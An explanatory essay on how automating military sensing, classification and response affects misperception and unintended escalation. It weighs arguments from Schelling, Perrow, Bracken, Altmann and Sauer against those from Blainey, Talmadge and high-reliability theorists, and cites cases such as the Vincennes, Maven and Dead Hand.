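# Misperception and escalation when sensing, decision and response run at machine speed

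## The path from sensor to response, and the terms used for it

Armed forces watch each other with radars, satellites, sonar, drones and intercepted communications, and they keep weapons ready to respond to what these detect. Before responding, they go through a series of steps to work out what an observation means and what to do about it. For much of the last century, people did most of this work, passing reports by voice, telephone and paper. Computers have since taken over one step after another, early on in ships' air defence and missile warning, and more recently in choosing targets on land. Networks now link the steps so closely that a sensor reading in one place can lead to a response elsewhere within minutes or seconds.

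Strategists have long worried that two states could end up in a larger fight than either wanted because one misread the other. They disagree on whether machine speed makes this more likely, partly because they use terms borrowed from accident research, political psychology and nuclear strategy. The terms are easiest to understand by following a single radar contact from beginning to end.

### One contact

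Suppose a warship's radar detects an object 100 nautical miles away, closing at three times the speed of sound. If it is a missile, it will arrive in about three minutes. The ship carries Aegis, the US Navy combat system that links radar, computers and weapons, first deployed in 1983. According to *The shield of the fleet*, a Navy account of the system (Watermolen, 2025), the whole sequence from detection to engagement takes seconds.

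In the first step, detection, the radar sends out pulses and a computer sorts the echoes, with no person involved. The computer treats echoes above some threshold as contacts and those below it as noise from waves, birds or weather. Lowering the threshold catches more real contacts but also produces more false ones. Better processing reduces this tradeoff but doesn't eliminate it. According to Watermolen, the Navy now uses machine learning at this step to filter out noise and pick up hard-to-detect targets such as cheap drones.

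A single echo gives only a position. Tracking software joins successive echoes into a track, a history with a course and a speed, then merges data from several sensors about the same object into one file. The Aegis radar can handle more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). At this step, one aircraft can appear as two, two tracks can cross and swap labels, or a track can have no object behind it. These errors matter because a ship that fires automatically on threatening tracks must go many years between false engagements. Designers of automatic self-defence also want such tracks to reach the screen as early as possible, and every extra check takes time.

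Next the crew needs to know whether the object is friend, enemy or neutral. Much of this classification follows written rules about speed, position relative to borders and airways, and any coded reply to an electronic challenge. A missing reply could come from an enemy keeping silent or an ally with a broken transponder. This makes it an ambiguous signal, an observation that fits both a hostile and a harmless explanation. In July 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, attributes the misidentification to the Aegis system but also reports that the crew fired despite conflicting data, so the system was probably not the only cause of the shootdown.

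Assessment means predicting what the object will do next. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025) write that software may do very well at predictions that rest on physics, such as where a ballistic missile will land, but badly when it has to infer intentions from actions. A computer can calculate to the second when an aircraft will pass over the ship, but a more precise track does not show whether the pilot means to attack, to intimidate or only to take a shorter route home.

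The decision comes next. The training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)* describes a ship self-defence system with two settings. In the first, it displays a recommended engagement to the operators. It is then a decision-support system, meaning software that sorts information, assesses threats or proposes actions, and leaves the decision to a person. In the second, the automatic mode, it fires the weapons, jams, releases decoys, or does several of these together. It is then an autonomous system, one that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. The sensors and their errors are the same in both settings. Even a person with a veto may go along with whatever the display shows, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

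The last step is action. A computer calculates the launch time and intercept point, and the ship fires a missile. The response may also be milder, such as a radio warning or a decoy. A missile may fail or hit the wrong thing. It also appears on other people's radars, so the launch starts the same sequence on the adversary's side, where a crew has to work out why the Americans fired.

### Time and slack

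The decision window is the time between a usable warning and the last moment at which a response can still take effect. It is shorter than the incoming weapon's flight time because detection and classification take time at the start, and the response needs time at the end. Suppose the crew in the example needs 40 seconds to get a usable track and classification, and the interceptor must launch at least 60 seconds before the missile would hit. (Both numbers are invented.) That leaves 80 of the 180 seconds of flight for deciding.

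Tight coupling is a different property, though writers often treat the two as the same. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term in *Normal Accidents* (1984) for industrial plants in which one process follows another in a fixed order, with little slack and few chances to wait or improvise. In military systems, it means that parts are linked with so little slack that a fault or signal in one reaches the next before anyone can intervene. A loosely coupled process can stop and start again. For example, a reconnaissance photograph can sit on an analyst's desk until morning without causing a failure, and the analyst can send it back, ask a colleague or look at something else first.

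How tightly a sensor is coupled to a response depends on where somebody could still halt the sequence, and whether they have the time and information to do it. Speed alone does not establish tight coupling. A fast sensor that feeds a committee with a week to spare is loosely coupled, while Germany's mobilisation in 1914 was very tightly coupled even though it moved at the speed of trains. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND Corporation monograph, recounts that the army's inflexible plan depended on seizing Liège in Belgium. This would activate Britain's commitment to defend Belgium, at a time when keeping Britain out was a central aim of German diplomacy. Once the chancellor ordered the plan, he had no convenient place to stop.

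### Misperception and three kinds of escalation

Misperception is a wrong belief about what another side is doing, intends or will do next. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the standard work on the subject, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that leaders fit new information to what they already believe and tend to see the other side's conduct as more centrally planned than it is. They are therefore apt to mistake a malfunction on the other side, or a local commander's initiative, for policy.

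Misperception can occur even when the sensors work. In 1995, late in NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb Army, US ships fired cruise missiles at an air-defence target in western Bosnia. NATO's planners had chosen the weapon for purely operational reasons, but *Dangerous Thresholds* reports that Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw this first use of cruise missiles in the conflict as a major escalation. Better radar would not have prevented the mistake, because the leaders knew what had hit them and misjudged only why NATO had used it.

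The same monograph defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. Whether an act is escalatory therefore depends partly on how each side judges it, and one side may cross a threshold that it did not know the other had.

Escalation is usually classified by intention. In deliberate escalation, a state crosses a threshold more or less knowingly, as Germany did in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare to strangle the British war economy. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts deliberately but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalatory. The cruise missiles of 1995 are a clear example. Accidental escalation comes from an act nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised launch. On 24 August 1940, for example, a small force of German bombers hit London by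 mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin bombing British cities systematically.

These are ideal types, and the London case mixes them, since an accident provoked a deliberate reply. The Gulf of Tonkin incident is harder to classify. In August 1964, two days after a real attack by North Vietnamese patrol boats, the crews of two American destroyers spent hours defending themselves against further attacks that never took place. The United States bombed North Vietnamese naval facilities in response. The bombing was deliberate, but it answered an attack that had not happened, and *Dangerous Thresholds* observes that escalation based on false information resembles accidental escalation. An automated chain could produce this mixture fairly easily if software supplied a false track and a commander, acting in good faith,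 ordered a strike.

The labels matter for policy because each kind of escalation needs a different remedy. Threats may deter an adversary from escalating on purpose, but they do nothing against inadvertent escalation, where the actor has not noticed that there is a choice to make and first needs it explained. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, sound procedures and well-trained crews. These remedies can conflict, since measures that strengthen deterrence may make accidents more likely.

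### Four kinds of system

The Forge, following the researcher Heather Roff, places military machines on a spectrum from automated ones, which a person controls remotely or which repeat pre-programmed tasks, to autonomous ones, which select targets, learn and adapt. This spectrum combines acting without approval with learning, but a system can do the first without the second. A ship's self-defence system in automatic mode, for example, fires without approval but never learns. Whether and how a system's behaviour changes during operation also matters for misperception, so it is better to distinguish four kinds of system.

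The oldest kind of automated system follows fixed rules. Engineers specify which conditions trigger which responses, and the system's behaviour stays the same until they rewrite the rules. The rules may be bad, or a case may arise that nobody foresaw, but people can at least read them. Navies have relied on such rules for decades.

A frozen model learns its behaviour from examples, and engineers stop training it before they install it. Palantir, the American software company behind the Maven Smart System, uses image-recognition models trained on millions of labelled pictures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Nobody wrote the rule such a model uses to tell a tank from a lorry, so nobody can simply look it up, and the model does not adapt when the enemy changes camouflage. Models of this general sort are in service. Cameron Stanley,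 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, spoke of developing algorithms and "pushing them out", as quoted by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. This suggests that versions are trained centrally and then issued, although he did not say whether anything changes between releases.

A model that keeps learning after deployment adjusts its internal parameters, or weights, in response to new data, so within a month it may behave differently from the system that was tested. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, argues that operators can trust an autonomous weapon only within the range of its training data and test scenarios. A model that keeps learning can drift out of that range without anyone modifying it. It is unconfirmed whether any armed force has fielded such a model for targeting or weapons control.

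An agent with fixed weights is the newest case and the easiest to misdescribe. It is typically a language model with a goal, some tools and a running record of what it has done. In an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems*, agents combine intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, and an analyst picks one and requests strike options. When news arrives that the target is about to move, the analyst requests new options using only the aircraft already in the area. The system offers a revised plan that uses a munition with a larger blast radius and includes a new estimate of civilian harm. The model has not learned anything, in the sense that its weights have not changed. But its input now includes the earlier plan and the latest report, so the same satellite image can lead to different proposals at different times.

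In that illustration a person requests each revision. If the agent revised its plan unprompted, that would be autonomous adaptation, in which a system changes its own behaviour during operation in response to what it encounters. The learning model also fits this definition. Language models seem to have reached fielded decision support. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that Maven reportedly incorporates Anthropic's model Claude. In March, Reuters reported that the Pentagon had recently declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk (*Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, Newsmax, 2026), which leaves Claude's place in Maven uncertain. No fielded force has been confirmed to have an agent that rewrites its own plan and then fires without approval.

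### What armed forces are connecting now

Maven is the most prominent case of sensor fusion, the merging of many feeds into one picture. It began in 2017 as a project for labelling drone footage. Tom's Hardware describes a platform that draws on more than 150 sources, marks possible targets and protected zones on screen, and proposes which weapon to assign to which target. In SIPRI's terms, it is therefore partly descriptive (it organises data) and partly prescriptive (it recommends action). Palantir maintains that people select and approve the targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover this type of software, because a person still gives the order.

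Harper reports officials' figures of about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and Stanley's claim that Maven helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, which is about 340 a day, or one roughly every four minutes. These numbers come from officials with a programme to promote, and they fit poorly with the 20,000 active users that Tom's Hardware gave in March. The size of the growth in users therefore deserves some caution, though the trend is clear enough. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems for analysing data. Replacing each system also removes a hand-over. Some of those hand-overs only added delay, but at others a second person presumably looked at the data.

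Russia is reportedly introducing a counterpart, Svod, which combines information from drones, reconnaissance and battlefield reports into one picture for commanders and forward units. *The Autonomous Conductor*, an article from the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, describes Svod as less centralised than the systems Western states have tried to build, and as partly a remedy for officers' inability to make decisions in time.

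Automated air and missile defence is older and links sensor to response more tightly, as the warship showed. Nuclear early warning is semi-automated: satellites and radars detect launches, computers estimate where the missiles will land, and officers judge whether the warning is real before passing it to political leaders. SIPRI notes that American early-warning satellites also watch for non-nuclear attacks and can trigger missile defences. Russia and the United States also keep forces ready for launch on warning, which means launching nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before it lands. Just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said they intend to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that leaves open how much of the detection, classification and assessment before the decision will run without people.

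The literature is divided on how a shorter path from sensor to response affects escalation. The Forge argues that automated and autonomous systems make unintended escalation more likely, partly because they speed up command and leave fewer chances to turn back. A 2024 commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) starts from the historical record, in which provocative incidents are common but wars that begin without a decision by policymakers are rare. The two sides can agree on nearly every fact about Aegis or Maven and still disagree about whether a shorter path takes away the time leaders would have used to catch a mistake and hold back, or leaves them that time and gives them better information.

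## The case that speed and tight coupling make unintended escalation likely

Writers who expect faster systems to take away time to deliberate begin with two governments that would both prefer peace, and try to show how they could still end up attacking each other. These writers do not usually predict that generals will let a computer start a war. Much of the reasoning comes from Cold War work on missiles and bombers, which later writers have applied to autonomous weapons and decision-support software.

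### Striking first out of fear

The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. The chapter version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both men would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

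A simple model shows when fear of attack alone is enough to make a government strike first. Suppose the government loses *a* if it strikes first, whatever its rival was planning, *b* if it is struck first, and nothing if there is peace. If it waits, its expected loss is *p* × *b*, where *p* is the chance it assigns to being attacked. It does better to strike once *p* exceeds *a*/*b*. With *a* = 60 and *b* = 100, the threshold is 0.6, so a government that puts the chance of attack at one in three will wait.

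Schelling states the same rule in odds. A player attacks when the odds of being attacked exceed the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly waiting. Here the player loses 60 by wrongly attacking and an extra 40 by wrongly waiting. The critical odds are therefore 60 to 40, again a probability of 0.6.

Now suppose faster weapons let an attacker destroy most of the victim's forces before they can move, and *b* rises to 300. The threshold drops to 0.2, so the government that put the danger at one in three now strikes, although it has become no more aggressive and has learned nothing new about its rival. If both sides' forces could survive an attack, striking first would save little, and with *a* = 95 and *b* = 100 a government would wait until it was 95 per cent sure. For this reason, Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* called for forces that could survive an attack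 and would not have to go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights flashed.

Factors other than speed can also raise *b*. SIPRI is concerned that autonomy in surveillance, targeting and precision strike could threaten a state's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. It judges that large and varied arsenals will probably stay fairly secure in the near term, but that smaller ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may not. Leaders in the model act on what they believe *b* to be, so perceived capabilities matter as well as real ones. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a RAND study based on three expert workshops, concludes that a system for tracking and targeting missile launchers needs only to look capable to be destabilising. It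 adds that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already works.

Governments also act on what they know of the other side's threshold. Suppose one government, North, has a threshold of 0.2 and puts the chance of an attack by the other, South, at one in three. Even if South has no wish to attack and believes that North has none either, it can work out that North is about to strike if it knows how vulnerable North feels and how much North distrusts it. South's own estimate of the danger then rises close to 1, which is above any threshold it could have, so it prepares to strike as well, and each government now has good reason to fear the other.

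Schelling found that when both players are rational and fully informed, the initial danger determines whether they attack. Either it is enough to make one of them strike, in which case both do, or both can see that it isn't and wait. Further rounds of "he thinks that I think" don't add to the danger, so fear does not build up gradually, although he had first suspected it might. In his numerical example, the threshold was 0.5. A 0.2 chance of irrational attack on each side left both players waiting, while raising one side's chance to 0.8 made both attack.

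In the model, fear grows by degrees only if the warning system is imperfect. As with the warship's radar, making such a system less likely to mistake attacking planes for seagulls makes it more likely to mistake seagulls for attacking planes. A worried government can therefore make a mistaken "retaliation" more likely without deciding to attack, by telling its officers to accept weaker evidence. Its rival notices the greater danger and tends to do the same.

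How far this goes depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each side lets its own chance of a mistaken attack rise by half a percentage point for every point of increase it sees in the other side's chance. A one-point rise on one side then comes back as a further quarter of a point, and after many rounds that side's total rise settles at about 1.3 points. If each side reacts with nine-tenths of a point instead, 0.81 points come back and the total settles at about 5.3. The fraction that comes back is called the loop gain, the factor by which an action grows or shrinks after each side has responded once to the other. If the loop gain is above 1, the process does not settle.

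Both sides would be safer if both made their systems less sensitive. Schelling saw little hope of enforcing such a bargain, because a rival cannot observe the important settings, which are instructions about how long to wait and how sure to be before acting. He thought the richer side might do better to pay for improvements to the other's alert system.

### Accidents across a border

In Schelling's account, the players know what can go wrong, even if they cannot tell when it has, whereas Perrow's *Normal Accidents* deals with failures that nobody foresaw. His theory combines tight coupling with complex interaction, in which parts affect each other in ways that their operators neither planned nor can see at the time. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open while a control-room light suggested that it had closed. The operators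 relied on their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water that the reactor needed.

Perrow argued that some accidents are "normal" in a system with both properties, meaning that they come with the design. Nobody can list in advance all the small failures that might combine, and once they do, they spread before anyone understands them. Adding safety devices helps only up to a point, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Reorganising the staff does not solve the problem either. People on the spot need freedom to improvise when interactions are complex, but tight coupling requires strict drill under central control, and an organisation will struggle to provide both at once.

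A platform such as Maven is plausibly complex enough for Perrow's theory to apply, and it is tightly coupled too if little slack remains before a strike. The theory implies that such a system will eventually have an accident, but it gives no rate, so the accident could come next year or in two centuries. An accident within one armed force can lead to war only if a rival sees it and responds.

The political scientist Paul Bracken extended the idea of coupling to the forces of opposing states. *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* starts from 1914, when the European powers had interlocking alerts and mobilisation plans that outran political control once triggered. In his earlier book *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), Bracken argued that satellites and radars had connected the American and Soviet forces in a similar way. Each side's sensors would detect an alert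 on the other side almost at once. Commanders might not know what the alert meant, but they could not safely ignore it, so they would take precautions.

Suppose one side sends its bombers to scattered airfields so that a single attack cannot destroy them all. The other side sees the bombers moving on satellite images and orders its submarines out of port. Sonar operators on the first side hear the submarines leave, and their government now has evidence of preparations for war, even though every order on both sides was defensive. The two warning and alert systems have behaved as if they were one system, which neither government designed and neither can test because each owns only half of it.

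The system now involves more countries. Bracken (2019), in *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World*, counts the command and control of at least eighteen, including the nine nuclear-armed states, and treats the "system dynamics" of their interlinked behaviour as a subject in its own right. A government facing a single rival knows whose alert it is reacting to, but with eighteen countries involved, it may be reacting to one country's response to another.

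### Flash war

In Bracken's Cold War account, sensor warnings still passed through officers before any order was given. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer consider what happens without those officers. They describe a severe political crisis in which two sides have deployed swarms of armed drones close to each other. A swarm that reacts too slowly may be destroyed, so its control software has to respond to signs of attack within a split second, by evading or perhaps by firing back. The software could be responding to a false sign, such as sunlight glinting off metal that it classifies as a rocket flame, a sudden turn by one of the other side's drones, or a simple malfunction. If its swarm fires, the other swarm will then be responding to a real attack.

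Altmann and Sauer argue that nobody could test or train for such an encounter beforehand. This seems right for the most dangerous case, since rival armed forces do not share their software. They also point to civilian programs whose interactions have already spiraled out of control. In 2011 the pricing algorithms of two Amazon sellers raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million before one seller stepped in, though nobody bought the book. Automated trading also played an essential part in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, until a regulator's safeguards halted trading. Altmann and Sauer stress that two states in a crisis have no such authority above them.

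The term "flash war", for a conflict that machines start or widen before people can intervene, comes from the crash. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, did much to popularise it. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* describes two routes to such a conflict. In the first, machines react to each other, as Altmann and Sauer fear. In the second, people approve what machines propose. In the paper's example, a system warns that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwałki Gap, the strip of land between Belarus and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, and proposes several responses. The commander has only minutes, too little time to verify the warning or consult the contingency plans, so he approves one of the responses as a matter of procedure.

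This second route requires much less new technology. Altmann and Sauer acknowledged that the weapons they had in mind were not yet operational, whereas decision-support software like the commander's is in service now. The essay also gives a reason why software might propose the more violent option. The software's designers will probably have built it to maximise the chance of winning the battle, and a move that improves those odds may widen the war. This argument holds only if the designers left the wider war out of the calculation, and they could choose to include it.

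Altmann and Sauer expect their mechanism to operate only when both sides have autonomous weapons.

### Four claims that can come apart

The argument usually combines four claims: leaders will have less time, false signals will become more common, people will have fewer chances to stop the sequence, and competition will push states to delegate to machines despite these risks. Some of these claims could be true and others false. For example, a commander with ninety seconds to decide may receive an accurate warning, and one with an hour may still approve whatever the software recommends.

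Most of these authors begin with time. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) builds on the political scientist Barry Posen, who traced inadvertent escalation to the confusion of war, offensive military doctrine and the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. Johnson argues that shorter decision times would speed up this cycle of action and reaction and leave fewer options for de-escalation. SIPRI considers this danger most serious where states keep forces ready for launch on warning. France, China and India would take longer to launch, which leaves more time to discover a mistake.

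The claim about time is true only if faster weapons and opponents take away more decision time than faster sensors and analysis give back. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, worry that the need to fight at machine speed could increase unintended escalation, but they also expect that autonomous systems, used properly, could buy decision-makers more time in a crisis. The claim also requires that leaders would probably have used the lost time well. A president with ten more minutes might get a second sensor reading, which would help, or might just listen to increasingly frightened advisers, which would not.

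False signals can also cause unintended escalation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* reports the political scientist Michael Horowitz's view that automated early warning could in theory identify threats faster and more reliably, along with his warnings about brittle algorithms and more frequent false alarms. An enemy can cause errors deliberately, and SIPRI notes that machine-learning systems are particularly open to attacks that corrupt their threat assessments. In Johnson's example, a third party disguises itself and breaks into a state's nuclear command network, and the victim mistakes the intrusion for the prelude to a rival's first strike, even though every sensor may have worked correctly.

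The argument that machine errors make escalation more likely holds only if more of those errors reach somebody who can act on them, and if they look convincing when they arrive. A network that produces ten times as many false contacts but discards 99 in every 100 leaves the officer on watch with fewer than before. Fusion could make false contacts more convincing if one faulty source feeds several displays, because an officer who checks one display against another will then seem to have independent confirmation.

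The argument that human pauses help prevent escalation rests on Cold War experience. Altmann and Sauer write that people double-checked the false alarms of that period and held back, helped by missile flight times of 10 to 30 minutes, and that weapons built for speed would remove this safeguard. SIPRI describes a less visible problem, in which a person still makes the decision but lacks the conditions to make it properly. If a recommendation arrives without reasons, and its wording and layout favour one interpretation, an officer under pressure has little basis for questioning it.

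Losing pauses makes unintended escalation more likely only if somebody would have used them to catch a mistake, and if the people at the remaining checkpoints cannot make up for the loss. A person at a checkpoint will not always catch a mistake, as the case of the Vincennes showed.

Proponents of this view argue that competition leads states to accept these risks even when they can see them. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for tasks that outpace human reaction, such as cyber or electronic warfare. As Altmann and Sauer recount, he then conceded that a rival "more willing to delegate authority to machines" might force the United States to reconsider. The pressure should be strongest where fear is already high. According to NTI, Horowitz expects leaders to automate more of their nuclear systems the less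 secure they believe their second-strike capability is. Those leaders also have the lowest thresholds in Schelling's model, so the governments most inclined to strike early would have the fewest people in a position to stop a strike.

This last claim holds only if governments believe that speed decides battles and that their rivals will delegate, and if those beliefs outweigh the military's own reasons for caution. Horowitz himself observed that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker defeat as well as a quicker victory. Altmann and Sauer add that autonomous weapons could fire on their own side faster than anyone could intervene, which gives commanders a reason to keep people in the decision chain even if they don't care about strategic stability.

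## The case that leaders' restraint and better warning keep crises in check

Political leaders usually want to decide for themselves whether a conflict widens, and most writers who doubt that machine speed is dangerous base their argument on this. Some hold that wars start only when leaders choose them, whatever equipment their forces have. Others expect software to give leaders better warning, and a few think that an automatic response could deter an attack. These views are hard to reconcile, since anyone who trusts leaders' judgement has reason to dislike a weapon that fires without it.

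### Wars that somebody chose

In *The Causes of War* (1973), a study of international wars since 1700, the historian Geoffrey Blainey looked for accidental wars and concluded that there had been none. Governments often misjudged how long or bloody a war would be, but they knew they were starting one. In his view, wars usually begin when two governments disagree about which is stronger, so each expects to do better by fighting than by giving way.

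The First World War is the usual counterexample, and Bracken's argument about interlocking alerts begins with it. In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1991), the American historian Marc Trachtenberg argued that leaders in both Russia and Germany understood that general mobilisation meant war, so the Russians who ordered it on 30 July knew what would probably follow. If he is right, the rigid German plan made the crisis harder to stop, but politicians had not lost control to their armies' timetables.

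Both historians were explaining how wars start, and their findings are evidence mainly against accidental escalation. Misperception is central to Blainey's theory, because two governments cannot both be right when each thinks itself the stronger. According to his theory, software that led two rivals to overestimate their own chances would therefore make war more likely, although both governments would still have chosen it. The record since 1700 also contains few crises between nuclear-armed states and hardly any cases of forces responding to each other within seconds.

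The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge (2019) examined three Cold War cases in *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* and found little support for the idea that new technology is a primary cause of wartime escalation that leaders could otherwise have avoided. She treats technology as an intervening variable, one that lies between a cause and its effect. According to South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns*, she sees politics and strategy as the driving forces, with technology making it easier to act on them.

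In the 1980s, the US Navy planned to hunt Soviet ballistic-missile submarines with conventional weapons early in a war, which could have made Soviet leaders fear for their second-strike capability. Quiet submarines and good sonar made the plan possible, but admirals chose to pursue it, and they could have used the same boats to protect convoys instead.

Talmadge accepts that technology may sometimes be necessary for escalation, even if it is rarely sufficient. Where it is necessary, limits on the technology could have prevented the escalation, whatever the politics.

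Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, also puts geopolitics first but is more hopeful. He expects new technology to reinforce stability if the United States and its allies are the ones adopting it. He may be right about American intentions, but misperception depends on how Moscow and Beijing see those intentions, and neither is likely to find an American lead reassuring.

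Fear of losing control can restrain leaders. In a review of recent books on nuclear competition, Avey (2023) argues that the risk of inadvertent escalation makes war less likely between states that can destroy each other. A government that thinks a skirmish might get out of hand will try to avoid it. But this restraint depends on leaders noticing the danger, and a leader who wrongly trusts automated forces to stay within limits may take more chances.

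*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (RAND, 2025) covers AI in general and describes possible routes to a major war, but concludes that such a war is unlikely. Because major wars are rare anyway, AI could raise the risk considerably and that conclusion would still be correct. It also does not rule out smaller escalations.

Few people have tested this on experienced decision-makers. *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran in 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised a fictional nuclear state whose ally had a maritime dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. One randomly assigned group received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the other learned only that these were unknown. The players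 did not know that the organisers had scripted the rival to escalate in every round.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and more than 60 per cent of players in each combined several kinds of response. CSIS took this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

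The evidence is weak, mainly because the experiment had so few players. If the groups were about equal, a test of this size would reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 75 per cent of one group choosing an option against 25 per cent of the other. The experiment also varied what players knew about the rival's AI but not how much time they had. Players without the estimate did make more diplomatic approaches and worried that the rival's systems might misread them. This suggests that uncertainty about machines can make people more careful, at least when they have time for diplomacy.

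### Reliability and luck

A leader's restraint is of little use if a crew fires by mistake, so the optimists also need an answer to Perrow. The best-known answer came from Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, Berkeley researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control in the 1980s. These organisations had very few disasters, though by Perrow's reasoning they should have had them often. The researchers' approach, known as high-reliability theory, attributes this record to constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of reporting small errors before they grow.

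Carrier crews also seemed to have found a way round Perrow's dilemma that an organisation cannot combine strict central control with freedom to improvise. They followed rank in routine work, but when operations sped up, authority moved to whoever had the relevant skill, and even a junior sailor who saw something wrong could halt a landing. On this view, a tightly coupled system can be safe if the people in it know when to switch between the two ways of working.

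Nuclear warning lacks an important part of those conditions. A carrier crew recovers thousands of aircraft and quickly finds out when it has made a mistake, whereas a warning crew has never seen a real nuclear attack. It can rehearse with simulated attacks, but not with the rival's crew, whose reactions matter just as much.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons. He found more dangerous incidents than high-reliability theory would predict, and found that organisations were often slow to learn from them. He concluded that Perrow's theory was the better guide, even though none of the incidents had led to an accidental nuclear war.

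It is hard to say how much comfort to take from that outcome. Suppose there had been 30 serious false alarms, each independent of the others and each with a 9.5 per cent chance of leading to war. The chance of surviving all 30 would still be about 5 per cent. By the usual statistical standard, a perfect record over 30 alarms is therefore compatible with a risk per alarm of anywhere from almost nothing to nearly one in ten. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that judgements about AI depend partly on how people explain the Cold War's outcome. Those who credit luck will see added complexity as inherently risky, while those who credit planning and training will think the new risks more manageable.

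A more recent near miss, in spring 2026, supports either reading. Thorne's *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust* recounts a CNN investigation of it. According to CNN, American aircraft had already taken off to support the boarding of a Chinese ship when an official discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the ship's cargo.

### Better warning

Many of the mistakes in Sagan's evidence were human, so someone who accepts all of it might still want more software in the warning system. Horowitz notes that tired, angry or badly trained people make deadly errors. He also thinks that software could restore some of the time lost to faster missiles if it recognised a launch sooner. Leaders might then deliberate instead of making a snap judgement, although whether they would gain time depends on what the other side does with its own improvements.

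Distinguishing real threats from harmless signals more reliably would help even if it saved no time. Schelling's radar crews could reduce false alarms from seagulls only by missing more planes. Software that told the two apart better would reduce both kinds of error.

Better software could also weaken the feedback between two frightened governments. When officers accept weaker evidence, fewer harmless signals would be close enough to the threshold to count as threats. In the earlier example, with a loop gain of 0.81, a one-point rise grew to about 5.3 points. If better software halved each side's reaction, the loop gain would fall to about 0.2 and the same rise would grow to about 1.25 points.

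Some players in the CSIS exercise thought software might even be biased towards calm. A model trained on past crises would have very few examples that ended in war, so it would probably classify extra reconnaissance flights as routine. The same bias could make it miss a real attack, and a government that feared this might tell its engineers to correct the bias.

The main difficulty is that nobody has data on real nuclear attacks, so, as Horowitz acknowledges, engineers would have to train warning software on simulated ones. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre added in War on the Rocks in 2024 that machines often lack the context a person brings. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who in 1983 dismissed a warning of American missiles as a malfunction. He was suspicious because the system showed so few missiles and the early-warning radars had not detected them.

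An engineer could now write both of Petrov's clues into a program, but would find it much harder to foresee which clue will expose the next false alarm. An officer with wide knowledge and some freedom to doubt the screen may still be better at spotting that clue. The argument for better warning is therefore strongest for decision-support systems, and it gives no reason to let the software launch anything.

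### Retaliation without leaders

The case for automation as a deterrent starts from the fear that an enemy might kill a country's leaders before they can order a reply. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, for this situation. Once someone had activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had no working communications link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. By most accounts, special rockets would then broadcast the launch order to the nuclear forces. Horowitz notes that people still disagree about how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

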